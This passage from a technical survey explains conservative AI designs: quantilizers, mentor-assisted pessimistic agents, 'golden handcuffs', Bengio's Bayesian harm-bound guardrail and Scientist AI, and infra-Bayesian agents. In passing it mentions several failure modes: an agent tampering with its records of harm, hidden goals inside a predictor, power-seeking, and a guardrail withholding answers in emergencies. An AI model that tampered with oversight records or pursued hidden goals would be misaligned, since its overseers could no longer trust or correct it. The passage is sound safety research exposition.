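The expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If the base distribution has an expected cost of 0.001 and q is 0.1, the bound is 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the utility estimates, so it holds even if they rank the most harmful actions highest.

The table shows the benefit of a smaller q, assuming that the quality of the base actions follows a bell curve and the quantilizer ranks them correctly. The largest possible cost is 1.

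| q | Average quality, in standard deviations above the base | Limit on expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 3.4 | 1 (no protection) |

Each tenfold increase in risk yields a smaller benefit than the one before. If only one base action in a million would solve a hard problem, finding it reliably requires a q of about a millionth, which makes the bound useless. Splitting a task into steps also weakens the bound. A quantilizer that draws separately at each of ten steps with q = 0.1 can make a harmful sequence up to 10¹⁰ times as likely, whereas one that draws a complete plan with the same q can make it at most ten times as likely.

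*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, predicts that weaker optimisation of this kind would reduce performance too much to be worthwhile, because it restricts all of an agent's planning. The paper is more positive about limiting the time horizon used in training, which restricts only long-term schemes. Taylor's defenders can reply that quantilizers were meant for limited tasks, where a good answer is enough.

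A more basic criticism is that designers may not have a base distribution they can trust. *Embedded Agency* compares a quantilizer to someone who takes a random apple from a large heap containing one rotten apple, which is safe without inspecting them all, but it also asks where a trusted heap would come from. If a designer trains a model to imitate careful people, and the model takes harmful actions ten times as often as they do, the limit on the quantilizer's expected harm also rises tenfold. The protection weakens gradually, but relying on it requires someone to measure the rate of rare disasters. A base distribution that spreads its probability over everything the machine could do offers no such assurance. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules it analyses for power-seeking. This is compatible with Taylor's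 bound, which only limits how much worse a quantilizer is than its base.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that allows for errors in its world model. The agent selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the best worst case across those models.

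Such an agent would avoid anything new, so it also has a mentor, a person or trusted program that can choose actions for it. The agent hands control to the mentor when its own plan has a worst-case value of zero, or when a comparison using randomly sampled models suggests that the mentor might do much better.

The safety guarantee covers any event that a program of limited complexity can recognise. If the event has never happened, the agent will never be the first to cause it, with probability at least

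1 − (1 − β)/w.

Here w is the prior probability of a special model that matches reality until the event happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until the event, this model and the true one make the same predictions, so no evidence can favour one over the other. If β is high enough, the special model stays among those the agent considers, and causing the event looks worthless to the agent. The designer does not have to describe or even think of the event, and the mentor only has to avoid it.

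For example, a laboratory robot might never have mixed two particular chemicals. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires β to be at least 0.99999999, so the robot has to plan around models it considers almost certainly false. Starting with a period under the mentor's control can help, because it raises the probability of the true model before the agent acts alone.

Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as its mentor and asks for help less and less often. It can also do better. In one of their examples, a mentor tosses a coin to choose between an action worth 1 and one worth ½, and the agent learns to favour the first. But the proof gives no rate, so the agent may need help for a very long time. The agent also relies on the mentor to make useful discoveries, and once the mentor has done something, the guarantee no longer rules out the agent doing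 it in worse circumstances.

The true world must be among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter argue that this assumption is harmless if the set of models includes every computable one. However, nobody can run an agent with such a set, and they say that their agent is practical only for very simple sets of models. They hope that approximations will preserve the benefits.

A shorter list of hypotheses may leave out the true one, and pessimism then offers less protection than it seems to. The learner that saw 50 heads in 100 flips assigned 99.9% probability to a false hypothesis. With β = 0.99, a pessimistic agent would consider only that hypothesis, so its worst-case estimate would be the same as its best-case estimate.

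### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes a simpler way to make an agent pessimistic. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a large negative reward, −L. After long experience of high rewards, the agent has little to gain from a new scheme and a lot to lose. Suppose L is 100 and the agent expects 0.9 from carrying on as usual. If a new scheme has a 99.9% chance of yielding 1 and a 0.1% chance of yielding −100, its expected reward is 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, so the agent rejects it.

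A mentor takes over if the agent's expected value falls to −1 or lower, and also at random times so that the agent can learn from the mentors. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to match the best of several mentors, and that the number of steps on which it falls noticeably short grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3) over T steps. They also prove that its own optimising policy will not be the first to trigger any sufficiently simple kind of event. Their safety bound is tighter than the one from 2020, which also depended on the environment's complexity.

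The agent still needs a lot of help from mentors. The performance theorem uses a schedule in which the chance of starting a mentor's turn at step t is t^(−1/3). With a discount factor of 0.99, a turn at step one million lasts about 230 steps and the agent gets about 99 steps between turns, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. At step one billion, they are still in control about a quarter of the time. Increasing L makes the agent more cautious but weakens the bound on its performance.

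The proofs still require the true environment to be in the agent's prior. The safeguard also depends on the agent's experience. If the agent has often earned high rewards by doing something subtly harmful, that behaviour is familiar, so the agent has no reason to avoid it.

### A bound on the chance of harm

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues apply pessimism to a guardrail that checks another system's actions. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* compares the problem to consulting a committee whose members' theories all fit the data equally well. One member is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule that member, but the committee's highest estimate of harm is always at least as high as that member's.

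The method ranks theories from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if that theory holds at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and every theory above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − δ, at every step and for every action,

true chance of harm ≤ highest chance of harm under any theory kept.

This works because the true theory is unlikely ever to lose much probability. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The bound holds even when the data come from changing circumstances, but it requires a countable list of theories that includes the true one. If the list omits the true theory, the theories that gain the most probability may predict ordinary observations well but still underestimate a rare harm.

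The test of the guardrail used a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten hidden yes-or-no settings determined how much each arm paid on average, and the machine exploded if a single payment was too high. An episode lasted at most 25 pulls. All 1,024 combinations of settings were equally likely at the start, so a 95% guarantee would require α to be below about 1 in 20,000. With α that low, a theory with a tiny share of the probability could block an action.

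Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with a very low α blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it seldom blocked anything and explosions were common. With intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that averaged the theories' estimates. Even a guardrail that used the true settings was unsafe if it allowed a 10% risk of explosion per pull, because 25 such pulls have a 93% chance of causing an explosion. The true settings were always on the list, so the experiment measured how much reward caution gave up but not the effect of a wrong model.

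The paper also considers a faulty record of harm. One theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the system *records* harm. Their predictions agree as long as the recording works, so a cautious guardrail keeps both theories and can block the first attempt to tamper with the records. If an attempt succeeds, the records then favour the second theory, which is wrong.

### From the harm bound to Scientist AI

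The bound became part of a programme to build *Scientist AI*, a system that predicts what will happen without pursuing goals. In June 2025, Bengio launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it (Booth, 2025, *Most-Cited Computer Expert Wants to Make AI More Trustworthy*).

The programme's first major paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), recommends averaging over all plausible theories instead of acting on the most alarming one. If two theories fit equally well, and one predicts certain harm while the other predicts none, the estimated risk is 50%. Averaging makes the guardrail less likely to block everything, but the estimate is no longer a worst-case bound on the risk. If the correct theory has 1% of the probability and predicts certain harm, while the others predict none, the estimated risk is 1%.

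Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give a formal safety argument for this design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They convert most training text into records of who said what, so that the predictor learns to explain people's claims and goals without adopting them. Training never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers. A guardrail withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of harm too much.

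Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor to

C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with a similar training score, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number in practice. Experiments could show that a claimed value of R is too low, but not that it is right.

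Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 conversation turns for each of 100 users. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the probability of all 10,000 errors would be 10^(−20,000). They stress that this figure is only an illustration and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. If one false belief caused all the errors, the probability could be close to 1%.

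The theorem covers hidden goals in the predictor but not honest mistakes. It measures danger by what exact Bayesian reasoning would conclude from the prior and the data. If that reasoning wrongly concludes that a new compound is harmless, a predictor that approves the compound's release counts as safe. Bengio and colleagues say that the posterior may be mistaken and that their theorems do not establish whether it recognises the relevant hazards.

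They also have to assume that small risks do not add up. If each of 1,000 answers raised the log-odds of harm by 0.01 and the increases accumulated, the odds of harm would rise about 22,000-fold. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. There can still be a trade-off between usefulness and safety, because the guardrail withholds answers, and withholding an answer in an emergency may be dangerous.

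Critics also doubt that the predictor's answers would reveal what it knows, because training can check answers only about things that appear in the data. This is the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio replies that the system would describe hidden causes in ordinary language, so people could ask about them. The 2026 paper claims only a partial solution, since a neural network may hold beliefs it cannot put into words.

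*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum essay, argues that the method would fall short in both theory and practice, and could have the same alignment failures as agents. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio in April 2026, reports a further worry that it will cost too much and arrive too late. Bengio answers that the predictor can also become the core of a capable agent. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the predictor a more modest role, as one safeguard alongside independent verification and operational controls. This combination would help most where those controls don't rely on the predictor's own estimates.

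### Describing only part of the world

The 2024 harm-bound paper listed an open problem: whether theories that describe only part of the world could replace complete ones. *Infra-Bayesianism*, which Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in online posts in 2020, uses such partial descriptions. A hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, called a *credal set* in the simplest version. The hypothesis is true if reality matches any member of the set, and the agent judges each policy by its worst result within the set.

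Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) explains the worst-case rule with bets on an urn of red and black balls. Suppose an agent knows only that between 30% and 70% of the balls are red. One bet pays 100 if the next ball is red, and another pays 100 if it is black. A Bayesian who treats the colours alike values each bet at 50. Under the worst-case rule, the first is worth 100 × 0.3 = 30 and the second is worth 100 × (1 − 0.7) = 30. The two together are worth 100, because one of them must win. The rule can explain why people often prefer bets with known odds in a way that no single prior can explain.

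This approach would have helped the learner whose only hypotheses were that a coin lands heads with probability 0.4 or 0.7. It could instead have considered the hypotheses that this probability is between 0.35 and 0.55 on every flip, or between 0.6 and 0.8 on every flip. The first is true of a fair coin and of a coin whose probability of heads varies within those limits for reasons too complicated to model, so the learner no longer needs an exact description of its environment.

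Appel and Kosoy's *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) studies how much such an agent loses while it learns. In one class of hypotheses, each hypothesis recommends a single action in each situation and predicts only that, if the agent takes it, a score based on the reward and the next state will reach a certain average. It predicts nothing about the other actions. A robot could learn from such a hypothesis that a marked corridor is reliable without modeling the rest of the building.

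At least one partial description must still be true. If only 10% of the balls in the urn are red, the agent may pay 30 for a bet worth 10. An error of ε in the lower limit costs at most 100ε on each such bet, so the loss shrinks with the error. But a description of a water tank that rules out a pressure surge is false if a surge occurs, as it was for the shield.

Wider sets are more likely to contain the truth, but they make the agent less useful. If the agent knew nothing about the urn, it would value each bet at zero. The same trade-off applies to robust shields when their ranges of probabilities are wide. The worst-case rule can also fail to distinguish a safer action from a riskier one. If a set allows for certain disaster after either action, both actions have the same worst case, even if one is far less likely to cause disaster.

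Ebtekar and Cohen's agent acts cautiously under deep ignorance using a single very broad prior instead of sets of distributions. But that prior has to contain the true environment, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism weakens. Whether infra-Bayesianism keeps this advantage in practice depends partly on computation, the subject of *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports an advantage over standard agents in the worst case. These agents optimise for the worst case, so a designer would also need to know how much reward they give up in ordinary conditions.
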